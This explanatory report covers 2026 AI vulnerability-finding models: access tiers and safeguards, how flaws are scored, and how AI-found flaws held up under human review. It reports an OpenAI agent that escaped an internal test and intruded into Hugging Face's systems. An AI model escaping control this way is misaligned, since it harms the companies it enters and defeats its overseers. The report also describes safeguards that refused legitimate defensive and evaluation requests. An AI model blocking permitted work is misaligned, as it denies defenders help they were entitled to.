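All three levels include Mythos models, so a volunteer maintainer can now apply for a version of the model that only a few dozen organisations had in April. Every level forbids some uses, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Approval covers an organisation's own security work, so a firm that wants to use the models for its clients has to apply again.

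OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) describes a different arrangement, with three levels of access. Everyone got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group protecting critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI had trained that version mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. In one example, a user asks for an exploit for a published flaw to check that a patch works. The standard version refuses and offers a safer check, while a verified defender gets the exploit. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will try it against a live system. OpenAI still blocked verified defenders' requests for help with stealing passwords, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems. It expected to admit more people as it got better at verifying them.

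In August Anthropic extended Mythos 5 to defenders it had vetted less closely. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*, the company reasoned that direct, unrestricted access carries the most risk, and that the risk falls sharply when people receive only a finished defensive product, such as a patch or an alert. Anthropic runs the model inside Claude Security, where each flaw comes with ratings for severity and confidence, and a person must approve any fix. It also began working with security companies to put Mythos 5 into the tools that protect hospitals, utilities and banks. Users of those tools will not write instructions for the model.

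This partly answers the complaint about access, since a hospital could benefit from Mythos 5 without employing anyone who knows how to use it. It also depends on customers scanning only their own code, because a list of unpatched flaws in somebody else's software would be useful to an attacker even without the exploits.

### What safeguards and vetting cost

The most obvious harm is to people whose legitimate work gets blocked. When Fable 5 launched, Axios quoted Anthropic's Dianne Penn as saying the company was being deliberately conservative. The letter's signatories recalled that security professionals had joked about the protections on the first day. The classifier Anthropic added in July then flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

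The launch figure of under 5% is an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security, so it is a poor guide to how often security researchers get blocked. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not test the model fully because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. This makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims about its model, and such checks were one of the things critics had asked for in April. Anthropic has eased the problem in some later models. Claude Opus 5 passes cyber requests to the older model less often than Fable 5 did, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

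A blocked request matters most in an emergency. In July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered an intruder in its systems. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the safeguards blocked their requests, Aspen Digital reports, and they turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run themselves. The intruder turned out to be an AI agent from OpenAI that had escaped during an internal test, so neither a restricted release nor a safeguarded one would have prevented the escape. But the safeguards on the commercial models slowed Hugging Face's response. Vetted access would have helped only if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand, since even a two-day review is long during an attack.

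Monitoring also reduces privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to spot attacks spread over many requests. It promises not to train models on the data and logs every time an employee views it. Some evaluators still withheld their private test questions. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned businesses that safety monitoring was now closely linked to possible government access. Privacy is a particular concern for security teams, whose conversations with a model may describe unfixed holes in their own defences. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer surveillance in return for fewer filters. Some organisations have exemptions, and Anthropic plans to let others keep the records on cloud systems they control.

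Anthropic's vetting rules also favour established firms in countries where recognised certificates for testers are common. Individual applicants need government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access, and lacks an industry accreditation or a published record of finding flaws, must have been in business for a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and provide evidence of recent work. High demand is delaying reviews at that level, and independent researchers cannot apply for it, however skilled they are. The rules are at least published, and an applicant who fails can try again after seven days.

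Safeguards and vetting let many more people use the model than Project Glasswing did, but they do not remove Schneier's objection, because Anthropic still decides which of them may use it to look for flaws. Anthropic wrote the criteria, and it may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

| Position | Evidence that should change a supporter's mind |
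|---|---|
| Restrict the model to chosen defenders | Safeguards hold up under long outside testing, or attackers already have models that build exploits just as well |
| Lift the restriction | Unskilled people can do far more damage with the model than with public ones, and the chosen defenders use their head start to fix flaws that matter to everyone |
| Release the model with safeguards and vet defenders | People regularly get past the safeguards and carry out serious attacks, or blocked requests and slow vetting cost defenders more than they cost attackers |

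## How the severity of a software flaw is scored

Anthropic announced "thousands" of high-severity flaws in April, and Ottenheimer complained that the system card did not break them down by severity. Such ratings are usually based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10. An advisory council to the US government commissioned the system in 2003, and FIRST, a non-profit organisation for teams that respond to security incidents, has owned it since 2005. Version 4.0 came out in 2023, but *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 3.1, from 2019, is still the most widely accepted.

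### The version 3.1 formula

An analyst scores a flaw by picking a value for each of eight metrics. Four describe what an attacker needs: where the attack must come from, whether it depends on conditions the attacker can't control, what privileges the attacker must already have, and whether another person must do something, such as open a file. Three describe the damage to confidentiality (reading data), integrity (changing data) and availability (stopping the system from working). The last metric, scope, records whether the damage crosses a security boundary, for instance from a sandbox into the rest of the machine.

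FIRST assigns a number to each value. When the damage stays inside the boundary, the base score comes from four steps:

- Combined damage = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)
- Impact = 6.42 × combined damage
- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- Base score = impact + exploitability, with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

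A flaw that does no damage scores 0. When the damage crosses the boundary, the analyst uses a different impact formula and multiplies the final sum by 1.08, so the score is usually higher.

Two flaws can each give an attacker complete control of a machine but differ in who can use them. One is a network flaw that anyone on the internet can use without an account. The other is a local flaw that works only for someone already on the machine with administrator privileges.

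| | Network flaw | Local flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network: 0.85 | Local: 0.55 |
| Attack complexity | Low: 0.77 | Low: 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None: 0.85 | High: 0.27 |
| User interaction | None: 0.85 | None: 0.85 |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | High: 0.56 each | High: 0.56 each |
| Impact | 5.873 | 5.873 |
| Exploitability | 3.887 | 0.799 |
| Sum | 9.760 | 6.672 |
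| Base score | 9.8 (critical) | 6.7 (medium) |

The ratings in the last row follow fixed bands: low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. The damage is identical, so the 3.1-point difference comes entirely from the access an attacker needs. FIRST scores flaws that can be exploited over a network higher because more people can reach a machine that way than can get onto it directly.

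The missing login check in Carrel, the invented program for clinics, scores 7.5. It is as easy to reach as the network flaw, but it only lets an intruder read letters, not alter them or shut the program down.

In the formula, "exploitability" has a narrower meaning than usual in security. It covers the access, conditions and help that an attack requires, but not how long a skilled person or an AI model would need to write a working exploit.

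FIRST's experts sorted a set of real flaws into severity levels, and hired mathematicians then fitted the equation's constants to those judgements rather than to records of real attacks. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) tested the result for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They asked 12 of the experts to compare 66 combinations of metric values, which together covered 90% of the flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database. The published scores differed from the nearest scoring consistent with the experts' pooled answers by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The equation therefore closely reproduces its maintainers' opinions, but the test did not cover whether those opinions match the harm that flaws cause.

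### What version 4.0 changed

CVSS version 4.0 dropped the Scope metric, which had confused analysts for years. Analysts now rate damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems. They also record whether an attack depends on circumstances such as winning a race between two processes, and whether the victim must take a deliberate step or only do something routine, such as visit a page.

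FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaces the equation with a ranking. Its developers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of values into 270 groups of similar severity, and experts ranked the groups by comparing examples from them. A lookup table gives each group a score, with small adjustments within the group.

Version 4.0 also labels each score by the metrics used to calculate it. A CVSS-B score uses only the base metrics. A CVSS-BT score adds threat metrics, which cover whether attackers are using the flaw or exploit code is public, and a CVSS-BTE score also includes the circumstances of a particular organisation. Public databases usually give only the base score, because the other metrics vary by organisation and over time. Unless someone enters threat information, version 4.0 calculates the score as if attackers were already using the flaw.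 A high CVSS-B score on a newly discovered flaw is therefore not evidence that a working exploit exists.

### Instruments for likelihood and urgency

A hospital with two hundred flaws to fix and one technician also needs to know which flaws attackers are likely to use. FIRST publishes a second tool for this, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). This machine-learning model estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its inputs include the vendor, the age of the flaw, the wording of its description, public exploit code and signs of attacks detected by sensors. FIRST updates the scores daily.

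EPSS scores cover only 30 days, so small ones can be misleading. Hellsten and colleagues convert them to yearly probabilities by assuming that the monthly risk stays the same. If p is the 30-day probability, the probability over a year is 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30). A flaw with a 1% chance of exploitation over 30 days has about an 11.5% chance over a year.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which lists flaws that attackers have used. It is a record of the past and makes no forecast. In August 2023 it had 984 entries, about 0.5% of all CVEs. Hellsten and colleagues note that a flaw may stay off the list because its vendor has not acknowledged it or because no patch exists, so absence from the catalogue doesn't show that a flaw is safe. (Three of them work for Lockheed Martin, which has a competing threat score of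 its own.)

When Microsoft releases patches for its own products, it rates each flaw as "Exploitation Detected", "Exploitation More Likely", "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely". Its engineers know the code better than outsiders do, but they are predicting what attackers will manage. AI has already exploited at least one flaw rated unlikely to be exploited.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a number. Carnegie Mellon University, home of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), developed it in 2019, and CISA has its own version. An organisation using CISA's version works down a decision tree with four questions:

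1. Are attackers already using the flaw, or is there at least a public demonstration of an exploit?
2. Could an attacker automate the early steps of an attack, up to and including the exploit itself?
3. Does the flaw give an attacker total control of the software, or only partial control?
4. How much would an attack disrupt the organisation's essential work or harm the public?

The answers lead to one of four labels. "Track" means the organisation should fix the flaw on its normal schedule, and "Track*" means it should also monitor the flaw more closely. "Attend" means fixing it sooner than usual, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible and informing the organisation's leadership.

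### One flaw through all five

Suppose the local flaw from the earlier table is in a Windows driver. Microsoft publishes a patch, and a month later a criminal gang starts using the flaw to take full control of computers it has already broken into. The EPSS figures and Microsoft's first rating below are invented, but the other answers follow from each instrument's rules.

| Instrument | On the day of the patch | After the gang's attacks |
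|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 base score | 6.7, medium | 6.7, medium |
| EPSS | 1% in the next 30 days | 20% in the next 30 days |
| CISA's catalogue | Not listed | Listed, once CISA has evidence |
| Microsoft's rating | Exploitation More Likely | Exploitation Detected, if Microsoft updates it |
| SSVC, for a hospital's patient monitors | Fix on the normal schedule | Act |
| SSVC, for a camera club's website | Fix on the normal schedule | Track |

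A technician who patched only flaws rated high or critical would leave this one open throughout, while one who followed the catalogue would wait a month and then patch it quickly. The hospital and the camera club reach opposite decisions about the flaw, and both may be right, because an attack on the club would hurt hardly anyone.

Scoring systems also conflict on real flaws. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) compared four systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The systems were CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, an academic model unrelated to Microsoft's rating of the same name. When they sorted the scores into categories, agreement between any two systems was close to chance. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four.

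Some of that disagreement comes from how Koscinski and colleagues binned the scores. They divided both CVSS and EPSS into ten equal bins, but most EPSS scores are close to zero while most CVSS scores are in the upper half of the scale. The two systems would therefore rarely put a flaw in the same bin, even if they ranked every flaw in the same order. Comparing the rankings avoids this problem, and those had a weak to moderate correlation. The small overlap among the top-ranked flaws is more troubling for defenders, because they start with those flaws.

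CVSS also flags too many flaws, while EPSS misses many that attackers exploit. A team that worked through the top three bins would have had to patch more than half of the flaws under CVSS but only four under EPSS. However, fewer than 20% of the flaws that later entered CISA's catalogue had reached an EPSS score of 50% beforehand. That threshold is high, since exploitation is rare and a flaw with a 10% chance of being exploited may deserve attention well before one with a 0.1% chance. But a lower threshold would not have caught every exploited flaw, because more than a fifth of them had no EPSS score before attackers used them, as Hellsten and colleagues point out in their summary of the study.

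EPSS also learns from past attacks. Hellsten and colleagues compared scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers struck in 2015, and found that EPSS gives very low scores to equipment in power substations. They attribute this to the difficulty criminals have making money from such equipment. A hostile state may not care about money. If AI models make exploits much easier to build, attackers may also start using flaws that weren't worth the effort before, and EPSS would underestimate the risk until its makers retrained it on the new attacks.

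EPSS and CISA's catalogue help little with unpublished flaws because both cover only flaws with CVE records. When a company announces that its model has found thousands of undisclosed vulnerabilities, outsiders can't look up how likely attackers are to use them, and have only the severity ratings that the company or its reviewers assigned.

### How far people agree on a score

Different databases can give the same flaw very different scores. The National Vulnerability Database gives CVE-2023-29578 a score of 8.8, while the security company Snyk gives it 5.5, according to *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026). A maintainer who treats high-severity flaws as urgent would rush to fix this one based on the first score but not the second.

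In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score flaws under version 3.1. Each person scored four of eight flaws from written descriptions. One was a flaw in the Chrome browser that an attacker could trigger by getting someone to open a malicious file from the web. About 70% of participants chose "network" as the attack vector, which is the answer in FIRST's own examples, and 30% chose "local". For a similar flaw in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% chose "local", which is FIRST's answer for that case, and 40% chose "network".

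The effect of such a split depends on where the flaw's score falls on the scale. For a flaw that does full damage once a victim opens a file, the formula gives 8.8 with "network" and 7.8 with "local". Both are rated high, so a maintainer who looks only at the rating would not notice the disagreement. But if an analyst decides that an ordinary user's privileges are enough to exploit the Windows driver flaw, its score rises from 6.7 to 7.8 and its rating from medium to high.

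Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same cases again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. The metrics themselves explained more of the inconsistency than participants' experience and familiarity with the documentation did. Although 85% of participants thought CVSS was inconsistent, 80% still found it useful.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement over an average flaw. Wunder and colleagues chose common types of flaw and metrics that experts had told them caused disagreement, and two of the eight cases were security weaknesses that may not warrant a CVSS score. But in an earlier survey they cite, by Holm and Afridi, which drew most of its flaws at random from the National Vulnerability Database, 38% of participants' scores fell in a different severity band from the database's. The 384 participants used the older version 2 of CVSS.

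Organisations also score the same flaw differently. Software companies, research groups and others can become CVE Numbering Authorities, which issue CVE records and may add a score. There were 458 by mid-2025. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) examined 44,180 flaws scored by both an issuer and the National Vulnerability Database. For 73% of the issuers, the database scored at least one of a typical flaw's eight metrics differently. The disagreements were mostly about attack complexity, user interaction and impact.

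Zhang and colleagues also found that some issuers, including Microsoft, gave different scores to flaws with word-for-word identical descriptions. These cases are not necessarily errors, because the descriptions are short and the people scoring the flaws may know about differences that the text leaves out. After talking to the database's staff, several issuers and members of the CVSS group at FIRST, Zhang and colleagues concluded that some disagreements were human mistakes and others were correct. They also report that scoring has become more consistent since 2025.

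Preparation may help raters agree. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, eight people rated threats using the version 4.0 base metrics plus ten factors specific to AI agents. After each had worked through two practice examples, any two of them reached the same severity band about 92% of the time. The group was small, and the figure is not corrected for chance agreement, which can be high if most threats fall into one or two bands. Still, it suggests that people can agree on bands much better than the Chrome example implies. Carlini and colleagues likewise reported that human reviewers mostly agreed with the severity ratings Mythos Preview gave its own findings.

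### Who scores flaws in 2026

For years, NIST's analysts scored every CVE in the National Vulnerability Database, including those that already had a score, which provided a check on issuers. NIST (2026) ended this practice on 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. CVE submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were almost a third higher than a year earlier. NIST processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still did not clear a backlog dating from early 2024. The surge began long before Mythos Preview, so the model did not cause it.

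NIST now prioritizes flaws that are listed in CISA's catalogue, affect US federal systems, or occur in software the government has classified as critical, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026). NIST still lists other flaws in its database, but labels them "Lowest Priority" and does not schedule them for analysis. If an issuer has supplied its own score, NIST no longer routinely adds a second one. Anyone can email NIST to request a score, which it will provide if it has the staff.

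Many published ratings now come only from the issuer, which is often the company that made the faulty product. The company knows its software best but may prefer a lower score. Ratings are also harder to compare over time, because a rise or fall in the share of high-severity CVEs after April 2026 could come from AI models finding different flaws or from different people doing the scoring.

### What a score leaves out when a model's release is at stake

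CVSS helps a maintainer judge a single vulnerability report. A company deciding whether to release a model has to estimate what thousands of strangers could do with the model, and a CVSS base score omits or barely reflects five factors that matter for that estimate.

A CVSS score doesn't account for how many systems run the software. FIRST lists the number of customers among the factors outside CVSS, along with financial losses and public reaction. The flaw in Carrel would score 7.5 whether the program ran in three clinics or on a billion phones. A hospital can adjust a score for its own network, but nobody adds up those adjustments across the world.

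Base scores also leave out what attackers can do by combining flaws. Suppose one flaw, scored 6.5, lets a stranger on the internet read and change a few files on a machine. Another, scored 7.8, lets an ordinary user on that machine take complete control of it. If the first gives the attacker a way to run the second, the two together have the same effect as the 9.8 network flaw. Hellsten and colleagues make a similar point about industrial networks, where the damage often depends more on how an attacker can move between machines than on the severity of any one flaw.

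Patches hardly affect the score. Version 3.1 has an optional adjustment that multiplies the score by 0.95 once an official fix exists. The network flaw would drop from 9.8 to 9.4 and stay critical. Version 4.0 has no such adjustment. This is partly reasonable, because a patch doesn't protect a machine until it is installed. But a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the flaws the model can exploit are already patched on most machines, which the score doesn't measure.

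The most important factor the score leaves out is how hard a flaw is to find. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw, and in version 4.0 that the attacker has "perfect knowledge" of it. A maintainer who has received a report can reasonably assume this, since someone has already found the flaw. But a model such as Mythos Preview changes how much time, money and skill it takes to find one. Two flaws with the same metric values get the same score, even if one went unnoticed for 27 years and the other would take an afternoon to find.

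The attacker's skill also has little effect on the score. Version 3.1 counts an attack as simple if it works every time, regardless of what the attacker knows. Only another optional adjustment accounts for how easily attackers can get an exploit. It multiplies the score by 0.91 when no exploit code exists and by 1 when reliable code is widely available. The network flaw would score 9.0 in the first case and 9.8 in the second. A model that gave every amateur a working exploit would therefore raise the adjusted score by less than a point and would not change the base score.

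### Why the number of serious flaws is a poor guide

Severity scores leave out how widely the software is used and whether the model can exploit the flaw, so a company's count of the high and critical flaws its model found leaves these out too. If one model found 5,000 high-severity flaws in abandoned programs but couldn't exploit any of them, and another found three flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a working attack, the count would rank the first model as far more dangerous.

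High scores are also common. In the Koscinski sample of ordinary Microsoft flaws, more than half had CVSS scores of about 7 or higher. A large total of "high or critical" flaws may therefore mean only that a model found many flaws. That total depends on how much code the developer scanned and how much money it spent. If Anthropic had doubled its budget in March, the April figure would probably have been higher even with the same model.

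Scoring adds further uncertainty, because many flaws score close to the border between medium and high. A developer whose reviewers tend to rate the privileges an attacker needs as "low" rather than "high" would report more flaws as serious than a stricter developer with the same findings. The developer also has an interest in the result, since it may want to advertise the model's ability or reassure regulators.

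The number of flaws a developer has found and reported is also a poor measure of the risk of releasing a model, because those flaws are on their way to being fixed, even if slowly, and a release would let outsiders find others.

Maintainers can still use counts to estimate how much work is coming, and severity ratings to decide what to do first. A count can also show progress between two models if the same people score the findings and both models search the same code on the same budget. But a higher count shows only that the newer model is better at finding flaws. A decision about release also needs evidence that the flaws are real and that the model can exploit them.

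## Whether AI-found flaws hold up when people check them

A model that looks for software flaws can be wrong about whether a flaw exists and how serious it is. Anthropic pays outside security firms to catch both kinds of error, and the firms' assessments are the main evidence for its claims about Mythos Preview. Several software makers have also checked the model's findings in their own code, and not all of them were impressed.

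### From the model's report to the maintainer

Carlini and colleagues first had a fresh copy of Mythos Preview check whether the flaw in each finished report was real and interesting, which removed flaws that would affect almost nobody. For memory errors, where a program reads or writes outside the space it should use, they also used a tool called AddressSanitizer, which detects the errors as the program runs. Anthropic had earlier sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 such findings by Claude Opus 4.6, and all were real. Logic flaws are harder to confirm. When Carrel releases a patient's letters without requiring a password, the program does not crash, and no tool can detect that it should have refused.

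People then take over, in four steps that Anthropic described in May:

1. One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic's own staff, reproduces the flaw.
2. The reviewers give it a fresh severity rating.
3. If the flaw is real, someone checks whether a fix already exists.
4. The maintainers get a detailed report.

Some findings skip these steps, sometimes because maintainers ask for them unchecked. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers, with a warning that some might be false.

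### The 198 reviews behind "thousands"

When Anthropic announced thousands of serious flaws in April, its contractors had reviewed 198 reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if contractors agreed with the model as often on the remaining findings, it had found over a thousand additional critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

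A sample of 198 reports is enough for a rough estimate, although Tom's Hardware made the small sample the headline of *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*. Had Anthropic drawn the reports at random, the 89% agreement on severity would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, regardless of how many thousands of findings were awaiting review. But Anthropic sent reviewers the most severe findings first, so the 198 may not have resembled the rest. The agreement rate also doesn't show how many reports the reviewers rejected as false.

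### The May figures

Six weeks later Anthropic published results from a much larger review, covering more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| | Findings | Share of those checked |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by Mythos Preview, all severities | 23,019 | |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | |
| Checked, out of those 6,202 | 1,752 | 100% |
| Real | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Real, and high or critical according to reviewers | 1,094 | 62.4% |

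The reviewers rejected 165 findings and downgraded another 493 to medium or low, so only 69% of the real flaws kept a rating of high or critical. That is well below the 89% exact agreement in April. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the April reports may have included some that the model rated medium or low, but the model's ratings do appear to have held up better in the April sample than in the later one.

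Anthropic projected from these results that the model had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws in open-source code (6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870). The projection assumes that reviewers would confirm the 4,450 unchecked findings at the same rate as the checked ones, and Anthropic did not explain how it chose which findings to check. If the unchecked findings were confirmed at half that rate, the total would be about 2,480, and if none were confirmed, it would be 1,094. The estimate could also be too low, because it excludes the 16,817 findings that the model rated medium or low, and reviewers might have rated some of those high or critical.

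The same update also reported that Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence because it is private.

### What Anthropic had published by November

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its findings in open-source software. On 2 November it listed 37,966 candidates. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and accepted 6,009 (94.2%). The total includes findings by other Claude models, so the rise from May doesn't show that Mythos Preview got better.

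According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a candidate is any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis", counted before anyone has checked it, and the firms have not reviewed five-sixths of them. A "true positive" can be a flaw somebody had already reported, or one the maintainer is unlikely to fix because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November, mainly because many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings.

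The dashboard compares Claude's severity ratings with those of the firms for 1,868 flaws:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude and the firms gave the same severity rating to 88% of the flaws, close to the April figure. Most of these matches are flaws that both rated high. The firms agreed with only 56% of Claude's critical ratings.

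Even the 88% probably overstates how accurate the model's severity ratings are. The comparison covers only flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to high and critical ones. In the table, the firms downgraded 57 flaws from high or critical to medium or low. Reviewers had already downgraded 493 flaws in the same way by May, so most of the model's known overstatements can't be in the table.

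### Why maintainers often rate flaws lower

Maintainers know how people use their software, but a model reading the code may not. If every clinic ran Carrel on a closed internal network, its maintainers might rate the missing login check as much less severe than the code alone suggests.

Echo, a company that sells software supply chain security, reviewed the first 27 Anthropic findings that received CVE records. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had rated eight of them critical, and that only one stayed critical after maintainers and independent scorers reviewed them. Ratings differed for 14 of the 27, and the model's rating was too high in 13 of those. The model rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks, as critical and described an attacker using it to take control of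 other users' work. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3, or low, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

The model rated 23 of the 27 early flaws high or critical, but after checking, the number fell to 17. A maintainer who worked through the reports in order of the model's ratings would have started with several that could wait. The May review found a difference in the same direction, though 27 cases are too few for a reliable error rate.

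### Firefox and Cloudflare

Mozilla provided the best outside confirmation. Its Firefox 150 release fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reports that the release notes credited Claude with only three CVEs, which it says suggests that many of the 271 were minor.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* later reported that Mozilla had rated 180 of the flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low on its own severity scale. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. A moderate flaw would be just as bad but needs unusual and complicated steps from the victim, and a low one is a nuisance such as a harmless crash. The three credited CVEs were for separate flaws that Anthropic had reported earlier. Mozilla groups the flaws it finds internally into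 shared records, and three of those covered 316 flaws in Firefox 150, including ones it found by other means.

Two-thirds of the flaws were therefore serious by the standards of the people who had to fix them. But Mozilla counted only flaws it fixed, so its figures don't show how many false reports its staff or software discarded. Mozilla had also built its own system around the model to write and run a test for each suspected flaw and dismiss any it couldn't reproduce. A project that simply asked the model for a list of flaws might do worse.

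According to Anthropic's update, Cloudflare, which runs and protects websites for other companies, had found 2,000 bugs by May, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considered Mythos Preview's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) gives no totals but explains how much filtering the company needed. Cloudflare set up its system to over-report so that it would miss fewer flaws. A second AI agent then tried to disprove each finding, and another checked whether an attacker could reach the flaw from outside, which Cloudflare considers the most important check. The company also found Mythos Preview's reports clearer and less hedged than those of earlier models.

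A fifth of Cloudflare's bugs were serious, compared with two-thirds of Mozilla's. The two companies count different things, use different severity scales and write different kinds of software, so the difference doesn't show that the model did worse at Cloudflare.

### The curl maintainers' experience

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, was much less impressed by Mythos Preview. He recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that someone else with access to it scanned curl's code and sent him the results on 6 May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team spent some hours reviewing them and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug.

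Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months. He acknowledged that those tools had an easier job because they came first, and that the model might do better on other code.

Mythos Preview did not find every vulnerability in curl, however. Curl's next release, in June, fixed 18. The security company AISLE found six of them and researchers using Anthropic's models found one, according to AISLE's own report, which Paganini (2026) quotes in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*. Most findings also fell short when a security engineer spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI. The engineer listed 22 issues, and the curl team had accepted one as a vulnerability when Stenberg (2026) wrote *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

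The most detailed results came in November, after curl signed up for Anthropic's free scans of open-source projects. The first email reported 45 vulnerabilities. The team's verdicts appear in Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the very vulnerability it warned about.

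In 41 of 45 cases (91%), the scanner found something that needed fixing, which is about the rate Anthropic reports for its own reviews. Only 11% of the cases were vulnerabilities. Current models seem good at spotting mistakes but much worse at telling which ones affect security. However, the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, and curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg thought the findings so trivial that curl might leave the programme if later ones were no better.

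Yet in September an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had reported one of the worst flaws in curl for years. Curl's maintainers rated it high, a rating they had given only two other flaws since 2021, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. They brought the next release forward by two weeks to fix it. For curl's users that one report was worth more than the 45 that followed. (Stenberg doesn't know which model the scanner runs, so neither result is a direct test of Mythos Preview.)

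### Counting CVE records

CVE records can be used to check Anthropic's claims without relying on its own totals. In April the security company VulnCheck searched the whole database and found 75 records that mentioned Anthropic. Forty of them credited its researchers or their collaborators, and only one, for a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, was explicitly linked to Project Glasswing. Twenty-eight of the forty were for Firefox flaws and were published in February and March, before the announcement.

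By 2 November, Anthropic had counted 230 CVE records for its findings. The growth is real, but the two counts used different methods. VulnCheck read the credits in public CVE records, while Anthropic uses its own records, includes identifiers that are not yet public, and doesn't separate Mythos Preview from its other models.

Both counts also miss flaws that have no record yet and undercount those that share one, such as the hundreds of Firefox flaws that Mozilla grouped into three records. VulnCheck's April count of one record fairly described what outsiders could verify at the time, but it was a poor estimate of how many flaws the model had found.

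Epoch AI found that the monthly number of high- and critical-severity CVEs from all sources rose to more than 3.5 times the record from before the Mythos announcement. Other companies' models and human researchers contributed to that rise, so it can't be used to measure Mythos Preview's accuracy.

### Old software, unusable flaws and missing counts

Tom's Hardware also objected in April that many of the flaws were in older software and that many were impossible to exploit. The first objection confuses the age of a mistake with the age of a program. The OpenBSD mistake was 27 years old, but it was still in the version people were running. Anthropic's public list now includes flaws in the Linux kernel, the PostgreSQL database, the LibreOffice office suite and OpenSSL, which encrypts traffic for many websites. All four are widely used and actively developed. The list also includes obscure programs,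 and Anthropic has not broken down its totals by how many people use the software.

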